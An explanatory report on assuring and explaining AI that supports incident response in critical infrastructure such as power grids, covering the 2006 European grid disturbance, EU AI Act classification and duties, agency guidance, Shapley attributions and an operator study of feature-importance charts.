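# Explainable AI in critical infrastructure: the assurance needed for AI that supports incident response

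## AI in incident response and the assurance it needs

Explainable AI is a family of methods that give people information about why an AI system produced a particular output. These methods matter to operators of critical infrastructure, the systems, such as electricity, water, transport and communications, whose failure endangers life or essential services. Some operators have begun to try out AI that detects faults, diagnoses their causes and recommends responses. A grid operator can black out a region by following a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one. An explanation may help operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but it is only one of several kinds of evidence.

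Most infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Engineers often divide it into levels using the Purdue model. Sensors and motors sit at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the supervisory screens for one process at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, sort uses of AI by these levels in joint guidance with seven partner agencies. They place predictive machine learning mostly in levels 0 to 3. They place large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate text, mostly in the business levels, working where necessary on data exported from the plant.

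### The stages of an incident

Incident response means detecting, diagnosing, containing and recovering from a fault, accident or attack, and reviewing it afterwards. A widely used scheme from cyber security is that of NIST (2025), the American standards institute, which finalised its current recommendations in April 2025. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* describes the scheme's life cycle as three layers: preparation at the bottom, lessons learned in the middle, and at the top the incident itself, which NIST divides into detection, response and recovery. For AI tools, it is useful to split response further into diagnosis and containment, because a system can be good at identifying a fault but poor at choosing what to do about it.

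Physical faults go through much the same stages. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, most of them chemical engineering students, in the control room of a simulated formaldehyde plant. A quarter of the participants had an AI decision-support system. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the cooling water to a heat exchanger fails and alarms flood the screen. The participant has to work out which alarms matter but cannot repair the fault from the control room, because it lies out in the plant. They can only contain it by keeping the reactor from overheating or shutting down until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator should have restored the cooling.

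In a cyberattack, unlike a mechanical fault such as a broken pump, responders face an opponent who may have falsified the readings on their screens and may react to containment. A hasty restart can also destroy traces of the attack that the later review needs. Early on, responders may not know whether they are dealing with an attack or a mechanical fault, and a diagnostic model trained only on mechanical faults will probably diagnose a mechanical fault even if the cause is an attack.

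### Four kinds of system

An anomaly detector flags readings that depart from normal, but a person has to find the cause. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe two typical placements: a small pre-trained model inside a local controller, and a model that monitors data from a whole process for early signs of equipment trouble. Both are generic examples, not cases from named plants.

A diagnostic model goes further and proposes what is wrong. The nearest examples from 2026 are tools for sorting alarms, which is still some way short of finding a cause. EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the power industry, offers aLLarMa for free testing. Control-room staff ask it questions in plain English about alarms and network data, and it picks out the critical alarms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a similar tool from an American national laboratory, which runs its AI model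 on the premises.

A recommender proposes a diagnosis or an action that a person may accept, change or refuse. Power grids provide the most evidence on these tools. When a line is overloaded, operators can pay power stations to change their output (redispatch) or re-route the power by changing switches in substations. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of possible settings makes it hard to choose one. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool that tests tens of thousands of settings per second on a simplified model of the grid, checks the promising ones on a full model, and gives planners a range of options in under 15 minutes. Planners at two European grid operators are evaluating it. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut*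 (2026) reports a related trial that replayed 71 past days with German grid operators. The optimiser cut simulated redispatch by about 7%, but the operators said some of its proposals might not be worth the effort, such as that of coordinating with power-plant staff.

Both tools are used for planning rather than live incidents, and both search for good settings by calculation instead of learning them from data. This makes them easier to check than a trained model, which has no explicit list of tested options to support its answer. *Network Topology Optimisation*, from Britain's electricity system operator NESO, found that such tools for control rooms were at an early stage of development.

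An agent acts without waiting for approval. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has one in production that buys control energy, the reserve power that covers the difference between planned and actual supply and demand. The tool began as decision support, and between January and May 2025 Swissgrid turned it into what Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, calls a fully automated autopilot, with operators regularly reviewing the results. Steiner writes for the company and gives no error rates, and the tool handles routine balancing rather than incidents. Agents are also being considered for incident response. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a NIST concept note by Sheh and Stanley (2026), lists autonomous response to cyber incidents first among possible uses.

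The kinds differ mainly in when a person can still catch an error. After an anomaly alert, the operator diagnoses the problem and may notice that nothing is wrong. After a recommendation, the operator only decides whether to accept, change or refuse it, and people tend to accept automated advice without enough checking (automation bias). With an agent, a person checks the action only after it has been taken. Swissgrid's tool changed from one kind to another within months. Any safety argument that relied on operators refusing bad advice would have stopped applying on the day of the change, even if the optimiser's code had stayed the same.

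### What assurance means

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, and the claim must be specific enough to test. "The recommender is safe" is too vague. A more specific claim is that when a single line trips on this grid and all measurements are arriving, the recommended switching brings the overloaded line below its limit without overloading another. Engineers can test this claim with simulations and past incidents and state how often it failed. Assurance evidence consists of the tests, analyses and records that justify confidence in the claim.

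People can trust a system without good grounds. Swissgrid's operators were sceptical of the optimiser and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. According to Steiner, the company brought a team of interns into the control centre, who helped to raise the usage rate. That was a sensible way to get the tool adopted, and it may also have revealed faults. But a higher usage rate is hardly any evidence that the tool's choices were right. Assurance needs evidence that a system is "worthy of trust", as Sheh and Stanley put it, and not only that people trust it.

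Following the applicable rules is not enough for assurance, because rules have gaps. Grid operators work to the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any single element, such as a line or a generator, not set off a cascade of further losses. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double line so that a ship could pass down the river Ems, according to the *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2006) by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators. The neighbouring operator, RWE, ran an N-1 calculation and found its own grid highly loaded but secure. No rule then fixed how far into a neighbour's grid such a calculation had to reach, and RWE's left out failures inside E.ON's, according to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. Half an hour later the European grid broke into three parts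 and more than 15 million households lost power. RWE's calculation supported the claim that its own grid was secure against the failures it covered, but not that the two grids together were.

Average accuracy is also misleading because faults are rare. Suppose a plant is faulty in one hour out of every 1,000. A detector that never raises an alarm is useless, but it is right 99.9% of the time. A second detector that catches every fault and raises a false alarm in 1% of the healthy hours is more useful, yet it is right only 99% of the time. It also produces about ten false alarms for every true one, which may wear its operators out. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to know how false alarms compare with the base rate of true ones.

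### Who needs the evidence

The operator on shift has only minutes to act. In 2006, RWE telephoned E.ON at 22:08 to ask for urgent action on an overloaded line between the two grids, and E.ON's dispatchers changed the switching at 22:10. Day-ahead planners have somewhat more time. Westerbeck and colleagues report that planners take about 45 minutes over switching options in Germany and aim for under 30 in Belgium, so software has to deliver its proposals within 15 minutes to leave people time to review them. Operators don't have time to read a test report during an incident. They can take in a recommendation, a predicted result, and perhaps a short reason and a warning, but for the rest they have to rely on work that other people finished earlier.

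The engineer who maintains the system has days or weeks to examine it, and needs results broken down by operating condition and a record of what has changed in the plant since the last test. A safety assessor decides whether the system is acceptable for its stated use before it enters service. This takes weeks or months, and the assessor needs the full safety argument, including the tests that went badly. A regulator has about as long but is further from the system, and needs evidence in a form that someone outside the company can check.

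The investigator comes last and has months to work, but can use only the records that were kept. The interim report on the 2006 disturbance is dated 30 November, almost four weeks after the event, and the final report came later. To test the effect of the dispatchers' switching, the committee had to simulate it on the last available snapshot of the grid, taken at 22:00, ten minutes before the switching.

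### A line at 118%

A hypothetical case brings these needs together. Two transmission lines run side by side between two substations. One trips, which means its protection equipment detects a fault and opens the circuit breakers at its ends. Much of its power moves to the other line, which now carries 118% of its continuous rating, the load it can bear indefinitely. Because a line heats up gradually, operators may allow an overload for a limited time, here 15 minutes. Real operators have similar rules. UCTE notes that in 2006 E.ON's dispatchers could let a line briefly exceed its alarm threshold by up to 25% while they applied a remedy.

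A recommender now proposes opening a bus coupler in one of the substations, and predicts that the load on the line will fall to 94%. A busbar, or bus, is a heavy conductor inside a substation to which lines and transformers connect. Many substations have two, and a bus coupler is the switch that joins them. Opening it separates them electrically, so power that used to cross between them must take another route. Power in a meshed grid divides among all available paths according to how strongly each impedes it, so removing one path changes the flow on many others.

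The effect of switching a coupler is hard to guess, even for people who know the grid well. In 2006, E.ON's dispatchers closed a coupler, the reverse of what the recommender proposes. They had no time for a calculation and expected the current on the overloaded line to fall by about 80 amperes. UCTE's later simulation showed a rise of 67 amperes instead, and the line tripped two seconds after the switching. The investigators did not count the hurried decision as a cause of the disturbance, since the grid was already insecure by then.

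Before opening the coupler in the hypothetical case, the operator would need to know:

- whether the picture of the grid behind the recommendation is current, including the position of every switch that matters and any maintenance work under way;
- whether the 15 minutes hold at both ends of the line. In 2006 the overloaded line had a continuous rating of 2,000 amperes, so 118% would have been 2,360. E.ON's settings at one end allowed that for an hour, while RWE's protection at the other end tripped the line at 2,100;
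- how much of the 15 minutes remains once the recommender has finished computing;
- how the system arrived at 94%, on a simplified model or a full one, and how far such predictions have missed in comparable conditions, given that an error of more than six points would leave the line overloaded;
- where the displaced power goes, and whether the grid would survive the loss of one more element after the switching;
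- which checks nobody has made. Westerbeck and colleagues, for example, leave short-circuit currents and dynamic stability to the operators;
- whether anyone has tested the recommender on situations like this one;
- what the alternatives are, how long redispatch would take, and what happens if the operator does nothing;
- whether the operator can reverse the switching in time if the load goes up;
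- why the system chose this action over others, and whether the reason on the screen is what actually produced the choice.

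## What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding law on infrastructure AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties for such systems do not apply until December 2027. A company that breaks the Act's duties on high-risk AI can face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The guidance for operators from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners is voluntary, as is NIST's work. Sector regulators, such as those for aviation and nuclear power, can add their own binding rules.

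Most duties in the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A grid operator that buys a recommender is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These uses are listed because, according to *Recital 55* in the Act's preamble, the failure of such a system could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and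 economic life.

The list leaves out some dangerous plants, including chemical works. A decision-support tool like the one Amazu and colleagues tested in a simulated formaldehyde plant would therefore be high-risk only if it came under product law. Oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations are also outside point 2, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published this draft in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and still describes it as a draft on its help pages. Its general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

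The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the current definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

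The European Commission reads the term narrowly in its draft. For infrastructure, it looks mainly at whether the AI system directly protects the physical integrity of the installation, for example by detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. It excludes systems that only inform, support or optimise. It also wants providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The draft predates by two months the amendment in which the legislators added a separate paragraph, Article 6(1b), to make dangerous failure sufficient on its own. The Commission may therefore have to give more weight to failure in its final version.

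The European Commission considers infrastructure AI high-risk only if the organisation using it is also a critical entity, meaning one that a member state has designated under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, calls the result a "narrow gateway". The same pressure monitor could be high-risk at a designated waterworks and unregulated at a smaller, undesignated one nearby, even if equally likely to fail at both.

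This condition is awkward for vendors, who have to classify a product before selling it but may not know whether a customer is a critical entity, since the customer may keep its status confidential. The Commission says vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and buyers can demand this in their contracts without revealing their status. Both options would work, but they are voluntary.

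### The exemption for minor tasks

A system that fits Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The provider judges this itself, but must register the system and document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. Authorities can ask to see this documentation.

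A system that makes recommendations will rarely qualify as preparation. The European Commission accepts general background information, such as a list of the rules that apply to a case, but not a specific recommendation about the case, because it "plays a decisive role" in the decision. Sorting can be a narrow procedural task if the system only files items under fixed headings, but not if it ranks them by usefulness. If an alarm tool that picks out the critical alarms, as EPRI's does, were a safety component, its sorting would probably not count as a narrow procedural task.

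A tool that checks a switching plan after the operator has finished it is more likely to qualify for the exemption, because the Commission accepts systems that flag errors or contradictions in completed work. But if the tool proposes a substantially different plan, the exemption does not apply, because the tool is no longer improving the operator's work.

Providers cannot avoid the class by splitting a system into separate models. If one model detects the overload, another ranks the switching options and an LLM writes the advice, the Commission treats them as one system when their joint output influences the decision. Adding a human approval step doesn't change the class either, because it depends on what the system is for.

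### Three cases

The recommender that proposes opening a bus coupler to relieve a line at 118% is the hardest of the three to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page with examples from the draft, classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on "power load distribution, grid stability, or shutdown procedures". It does not classify a system as high-risk if it warns the control room of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads in time, or if it flags anomalies in grid data for an operator to check.

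The line between these examples is hard to see. The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several, it only gives the operator more options, and a false warning does not create an outage. Much of this reasoning also fits the recommender, since the operator could refuse its advice and pay for redispatch instead. But the point about false warnings doesn't carry over, because a wrong switching recommendation can create an outage if the operator follows it. E.ON's hurried switching in 2006 tripped a line.

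The line's own protection equipment would disconnect it before it was damaged, and the Commission tells providers to take such backups into account. But disconnecting the line moves its load on to neighbouring lines, and overloads can spread through a grid this way, so the equipment is not a backup for the supply. It is unclear whether loss of supply is enough to make a system high-risk. *Recital 55* mentions disruption to social and economic life, but the Commission looks for physical harm to people or damage to property, and in an example about road traffic it treats an effect on the availability of a service as insufficient.

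A recommender for live overloads at a designated grid operator is probably high-risk, because the amended Act covers systems whose failure would endanger health, and a blackout can endanger people who depend on powered medical equipment. A day-ahead tool intended only to reduce redispatch costs looks more like optimisation and is probably not high-risk. A recommender is not exempt merely because it searches for answers instead of learning them from data, since the European Union's 2026 list of AI technologies for certification bodies includes systems based on search and optimisation.

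The water-pressure monitor is easier to classify because both the Act's preamble and the European Commission name water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. A monitor that warns of dangerous pressure in a drinking-water network is therefore high-risk if a critical entity uses it. The same model sold only to reduce the pumps' electricity bill would be an optimisation tool, unless its failure could endanger people. An independent relief valve might weaken the case for calling the monitor high-risk. The Commission excludes an AI tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines partly because existing safety systems keep working without it.

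The preamble, though, describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. The Commission's road-traffic examples use this lack of necessity both to include and to exclude AI systems. The Commission counts a system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges as a safety component, noting that the bridge can be managed without it. But it excludes a tool for predicting road maintenance, partly because the road system can function without it. Providers therefore cannot safely conclude much about whether an AI system is a safety component from the fact that a plant would run without it.

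A tool used only for cyber security is not high-risk under point 2. The European Commission gives the example of a monitor that watches a grid's communication networks for intruders, alerts security staff, and operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid. Acting automatically does not necessarily make such a tool high-risk, since the Commission also excludes a decoy system that neutralises cyber threats in real time.

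The exclusion covers tools used only for cyber security. A tool might respond to a suspected intrusion by cutting a substation's controllers off from the control room. If it does so wrongly during an overload, operators could lose the means to relieve the line. Its failure might then endanger people, and the provider could no longer rely on the cyber-security label. A diagnostic model meant to tell attacks from mechanical faults is not purely a security tool either. Incident-response tools often combine these functions, so the exclusion will probably cover fewer of them than it seems to.

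### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the tested accuracy that deployers can expect, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. For the coupler recommendation, this should mean telling the grid operator how far predictions such as "94%" tend to be from the actual values, and in what grid conditions.

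Article 13 does not require an explanation with every output. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output "where applicable", which allows for systems that have none. A provider could argue that a predicted load, a list of assumptions and a record of past errors are enough for an operator to interpret a recommendation. That information may even be better than a poor explanation. The article also does not expressly require anyone to test whether an explanation matches what produced the output.

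Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available tools;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
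- stop the system safely.

These duties concern what the overseer is able to do, and they are easier to meet formally than in practice. An operator with a refuse button can override the coupler recommendation in the legal sense, but refusing may not be realistic if only six of the 15 minutes remain and no one has prepared an alternative. The Act requires oversight measures to suit the risks and the context, so a regulator could object to such a design, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

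Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups. The provider must also guard against attacks such as tampering with the training data. The article gives no figures. Technical standards should eventually clarify what "appropriate" means, but their delay is one reason the European Union gave for postponing the duties. A system that meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cyber-security requirements of Article 15.

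Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A grid operator must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident under the Act, and the authorities must receive a report within two days of the company learning of it.

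Providers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside certification bodies. The evidence for infrastructure systems is therefore less independent than readers may expect from the term "high-risk". A grid operator that wants an independent test of the recommender before it enters service must arrange one itself or rely on a sector regulator.

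### No right to explanation for the public

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. It expressly excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, so a family that loses power because an operator followed a wrong recommendation cannot use Article 86 to find out why.

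The exception is understandable, since the right suits decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan, better than the switching of a power line that serves a whole region, and detailed answers could help attackers. But the exception leaves the public dependent on the authorities to ask the right questions, because in this field the Act requires explanations only from the provider to the deployer and its overseers, and from the provider and deployer to the authorities, who can demand documents.

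Infrastructure AI is also exempt from Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The 2026 amendment changed how deployers can carry out that assessment but kept the exemption. The provider must still manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and critical entities must assess their own risks under the directive that designates them. Neither duty requires the operator to record, before the recommender goes live, who would be harmed if it failed on the operator's grid.

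### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but those intended for private companies have no deadline. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, so a private company's recommender installed in 2027 could still be exempt in the 2040s.

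It is also unclear what counts as a significant change in design. Swissgrid, which operates outside the EU, turned an old recommender into an autopilot. If an EU operator did the same without changing the optimiser's code, it might argue that the design had not changed. A regulator could reasonably answer that the approval step was part of the design.

### Advice from the cyber-security agencies

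The joint guidance CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 covers explanation in operational technology more directly than the Act does. The agencies want operators to request that AI outputs come with clear documentation of how the system reached them, so that staff can understand and check the results. Where possible, they also want operators to explore interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow directly, or tools that make the AI's decisions easier to understand.

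They are much less sure that this will work, calling it "an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for OT environments". One reason for doubt is that, by their account, the tools exist to help AI developers understand a model. An operator with an overloaded line needs to know whether to open the coupler, and doesn't have a developer's time to study why a model misread a sensor. The two parts of the advice are compatible, since it can be sensible to ask for explanations without treating them as proof. But a company that buys an explainable system and does nothing more has not followed the guidance.

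The agencies are firmer about LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They are concerned that LLMs can invent plausible but false statements and give operators wrong information. Read literally, the warning covers making decisions and not giving advice, so it doesn't rule out an LLM that summarises alarms for an operator. But the same concern applies to advice, because if a summary leaves out the one alarm that matters and the operator has no time to check, the model has in effect made the decision.

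Much of the guidance concerns evidence and safeguards other than explanations. The agencies advise operators to test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and on the live plant only when those tests are sufficient. Operators should also know in which conditions the AI fails, set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and train staff to check outputs against other sensors or their own senses. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice. Otherwise, one operator may repeat a failure that another has already reported to the vendor.

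The guidance gives few numerical targets. In its worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to raise equipment effectiveness by 10%. False alarms should be "rare" and failure detection "reliable", but the example gives no number for either. A company could meet the three business targets with a detector that misses the most dangerous kind of failure, if that failure did not occur that year. An assessor would need to add limits on missed failures and false alarms.

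### NIST's planned profile

NIST plans to adapt its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, for critical infrastructure. In the concept note of 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley describe a profile that will help operators choose risk-management practices and tell suppliers what they require. They list explainability among the sector's stringent requirements, along with the ability to fail safely and deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The profile should also support rigorous testing and validation.

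Determinism could be hard to achieve with current LLMs. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a consistent answer may still be wrong, so an investigator who reproduces it learns only that the system is consistent.

Sheh and Stanley mention diagnostic assistants with "traceable, auditable rationales for recommendations" among the systems that the profile may cover. These assistants would use AI bills of materials, which list a system's components, such as its models and data. A bill of materials can help an investigator establish which version gave the advice during an incident, but it cannot show why that version chose one switch over another, so the rationale would need separate evidence.

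The concept note is a plan and contains no tests or thresholds that operators could apply today. NIST's project page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, was last updated on the date of the note. It offers a mailing list and a community of interest, but no draft profile.

### Who asks for what

The table compares what each text requires or recommends and how binding it is. The second row covers systems that fit Annex III but fall under the exemption for minor tasks, and the third covers infrastructure AI that is not high-risk at all.

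| Source | Explanation | Validation | Oversight | Records | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk infrastructure AI | Output that the deployer can interpret; means of explanation described where applicable | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with tested accuracy declared | Trained people with authority to override or stop the system | Automatic logs | Binding from 2 December 2027, with fines; many older systems excepted |
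| AI Act, exempt under Article 6(3) | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | Provider's written assessment and registration | Binding on the provider |
| AI Act, other infrastructure AI | No specific duty | No specific duty | Only general measures to support staff's AI literacy | No specific duty | Literacy measures binding |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Request documentation of how outputs arise; explore interpretable models where possible | Staged testing before live use, then continuous checks | People involved in critical decisions; return to non-AI control at set thresholds | Logs of inputs, outputs and times | Voluntary |
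| Sheh and Stanley | A stated need, with no test yet | Rigorous testing and validation, with no threshold yet | Human oversight in some of the examples | Auditable rationales in one example | Voluntary; plan for a future profile |

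## Types of explanation and what each tells an operator

The EU AI Act and the cyber-security agencies' guidance do not specify what form an explanation should take. It could be a list of the sensors that most influenced the AI's output, a similar incident from last year, or a forecast of what happens if nobody acts. Each gives the operator different information, and an operator dealing with an overloaded line may have time for only one or two.

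### Two official definitions

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". This is deliberately broad: an explanation can be wrong or unintelligible and still count as one. They propose four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

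- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

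An explanation is accurate if it gives the system's actual reason for a decision. Many researchers call this faithfulness, and it must be tested separately from whether the decision is correct. A recommender can choose the right switch but display a false reason for choosing it. It can also choose the wrong switch and display its actual reason. This may be less dangerous, because an operator who sees that the system relied on an outdated switch position can refuse the advice.

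The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) as the property of a system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. A system can therefore be explainable to its developers but not to control room operators.

In a March draft that preceded the final edition, ISO/IEC (2025) divides the reasons an explanation can express into two kinds. A rationale is the information the system based its decision on. A justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system.

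The distinction matters for the recommender that proposes opening a bus coupler to cut a line's load from 118% of its rating to 94%. Suppose the recommender is a trained model that picked the coupler because operators usually picked it in old records, and a simulator calculated the 94% afterwards. In the draft's terms, the 94% is a justification, which is a legitimate explanation, but it would fail NIST's accuracy principle if the screen presented it as the reason for the choice. The operator on shift may not mind, since a correct forecast of 94% is a good reason to act regardless of its source. But the maintenance engineer needs the rationale, because a model that copies operators' past choices will probably go wrong when the grid changes.

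### Terms that are easily confused with explanation

ISO/IEC define transparency as giving the people concerned appropriate information about a system, such as its performance, limitations and data sources. A vendor can supply all of this without explaining any of the system's recommendations.

Interpretability is a property of the model itself. ISO/IEC call a model intrinsically interpretable if it represents its criteria and decision process in a form people can understand, and note that a model with millions of parameters usually doesn't qualify. A vendor can open its code to inspection without making the model interpretable.

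Traceability means people can follow an output back to the data, settings and model version that produced it. An investigator might trace a bad recommendation to a grid snapshot that was ten minutes old and still not know why the model preferred one coupler to another.

Stated confidence is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. "90% confident" gives no reason for the output, but it can help a system stay within its knowledge limits. Phillips and colleagues illustrate two ways of reaching those limits with a bird-identification program, which might receive a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify. For a grid recommender, the equivalents might be a substation its developers never modelled and a familiar substation with half its measurements missing. A good system would decline to answer in both cases, and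 the operator would need to know which one applied, because only the second might be resolved by measurements coming back.

### Attribution and the Shapley calculation

An attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. It is usually a post hoc explanation, meaning that separate software analyses the model after training. The software varies the inputs and records how the output changes, so it often needs no access to the model's internals.

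One common method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the gains of a coalition among its members. Here the members are sensor readings and the gain is the rise in an alarm score. Take a model that watches the flow and pressure in a pipe:

| Readings supplied to the model | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Flow alone | 0.3 |
| Pressure alone | 0.2 |
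| Both | 0.9 |

The method adds the readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the rise that each one brings:

- If flow comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a rise of 0.2. Pressure then raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, a rise of 0.6.
- If pressure comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2, a rise of 0.1. Flow then raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, a rise of 0.7.

Flow gets the average of 0.2 and 0.7, which is 0.45. Pressure gets the average of 0.6 and 0.1, which is 0.35. These add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

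For n readings, the share of reading i is the sum, over every set S of the other readings, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the score when the model has only the readings in S, and |S| is the number of readings in S. The factor in front is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the readings in S come before i. Two readings need four scores, but 20 readings need more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

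Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with typical values from past data. The shares depend on those values. If the past data come from a season when the flow is normally low, a low flow will look less unusual and may get a smaller share.

The two shares also hide how much of the score comes from the combination of flow and pressure. Flow alone adds 0.2 to the score and pressure alone adds 0.1, so if their effects just added up, the score with both would be 0.4, but it is 0.9. The other 0.5 comes from the combination, and the method splits it equally, 0.25 to each. An operator who sees bars of 0.45 and 0.35 could easily mistake them for two separate warnings, when neither reading alone would have caused much alarm.

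The shares also do not identify the physical cause. If the flow is low and the pressure high, a valve further down the pipe may have partly closed, debris may have clogged a filter, or an attacker may have falsified both readings. The software computes the shares only from the model and the readings, so if the readings are the same, the shares are 0.45 and 0.35 in all three cases. The right action is to reopen the valve in the first case, take the filter out of service in the second, and stop trusting the screen and send someone to read the gauges in the third. An operator who took the large share for flow as advice to restore the flow might speed up the pump, which would raise the pressure against a blockage.

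### What operators in copper mining and paper making wanted

Control-room staff do mistake attributions for causes. EXPLAIN, a European research project with 15 partners that ran from 2022 to 2025, built explainable AI tools for industrial plants. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of one prototype with 14 control-room operators. Eight worked in copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore, and six ran a digester, which cooks wood into paper pulp. The model forecast the copper result at one site and Kappa, a measure of pulping, at the other. The main explanation was a chart of feature importance, a form of attribution that shows how much weight the model gives each sensor.

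Most of the operators did not understand the chart at first glance. It guided them to the high-importance sensors first, but those who knew less about AI commonly mistook an important reading for a cause of the forecast result. Pulp operators were confused that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. It makes no sense as a cause of itself, but the recent values of a quantity often help to predict the next ones. Copper operators could not see why the model included variables such as the day of the month, which play no part in their work. Some operators understood the chart but disagreed with the model's priorities.

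Most participants also thought that the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results, and a few believed it could act on the plant directly, for example by changing reagent doses. Zhang and colleagues warn that such mistaken beliefs could make operators passive. During an incident, an operator might wait for the model to correct the problem instead of acting.

The study concludes that feature importance alone was not enough, because users needed explanations suited to them and their situation. The operators wanted to plot several sensors together, as they do in their existing control systems, and work out causes from the patterns. They also wanted accurate forecasts and an easy way to give feedback and see its effect.

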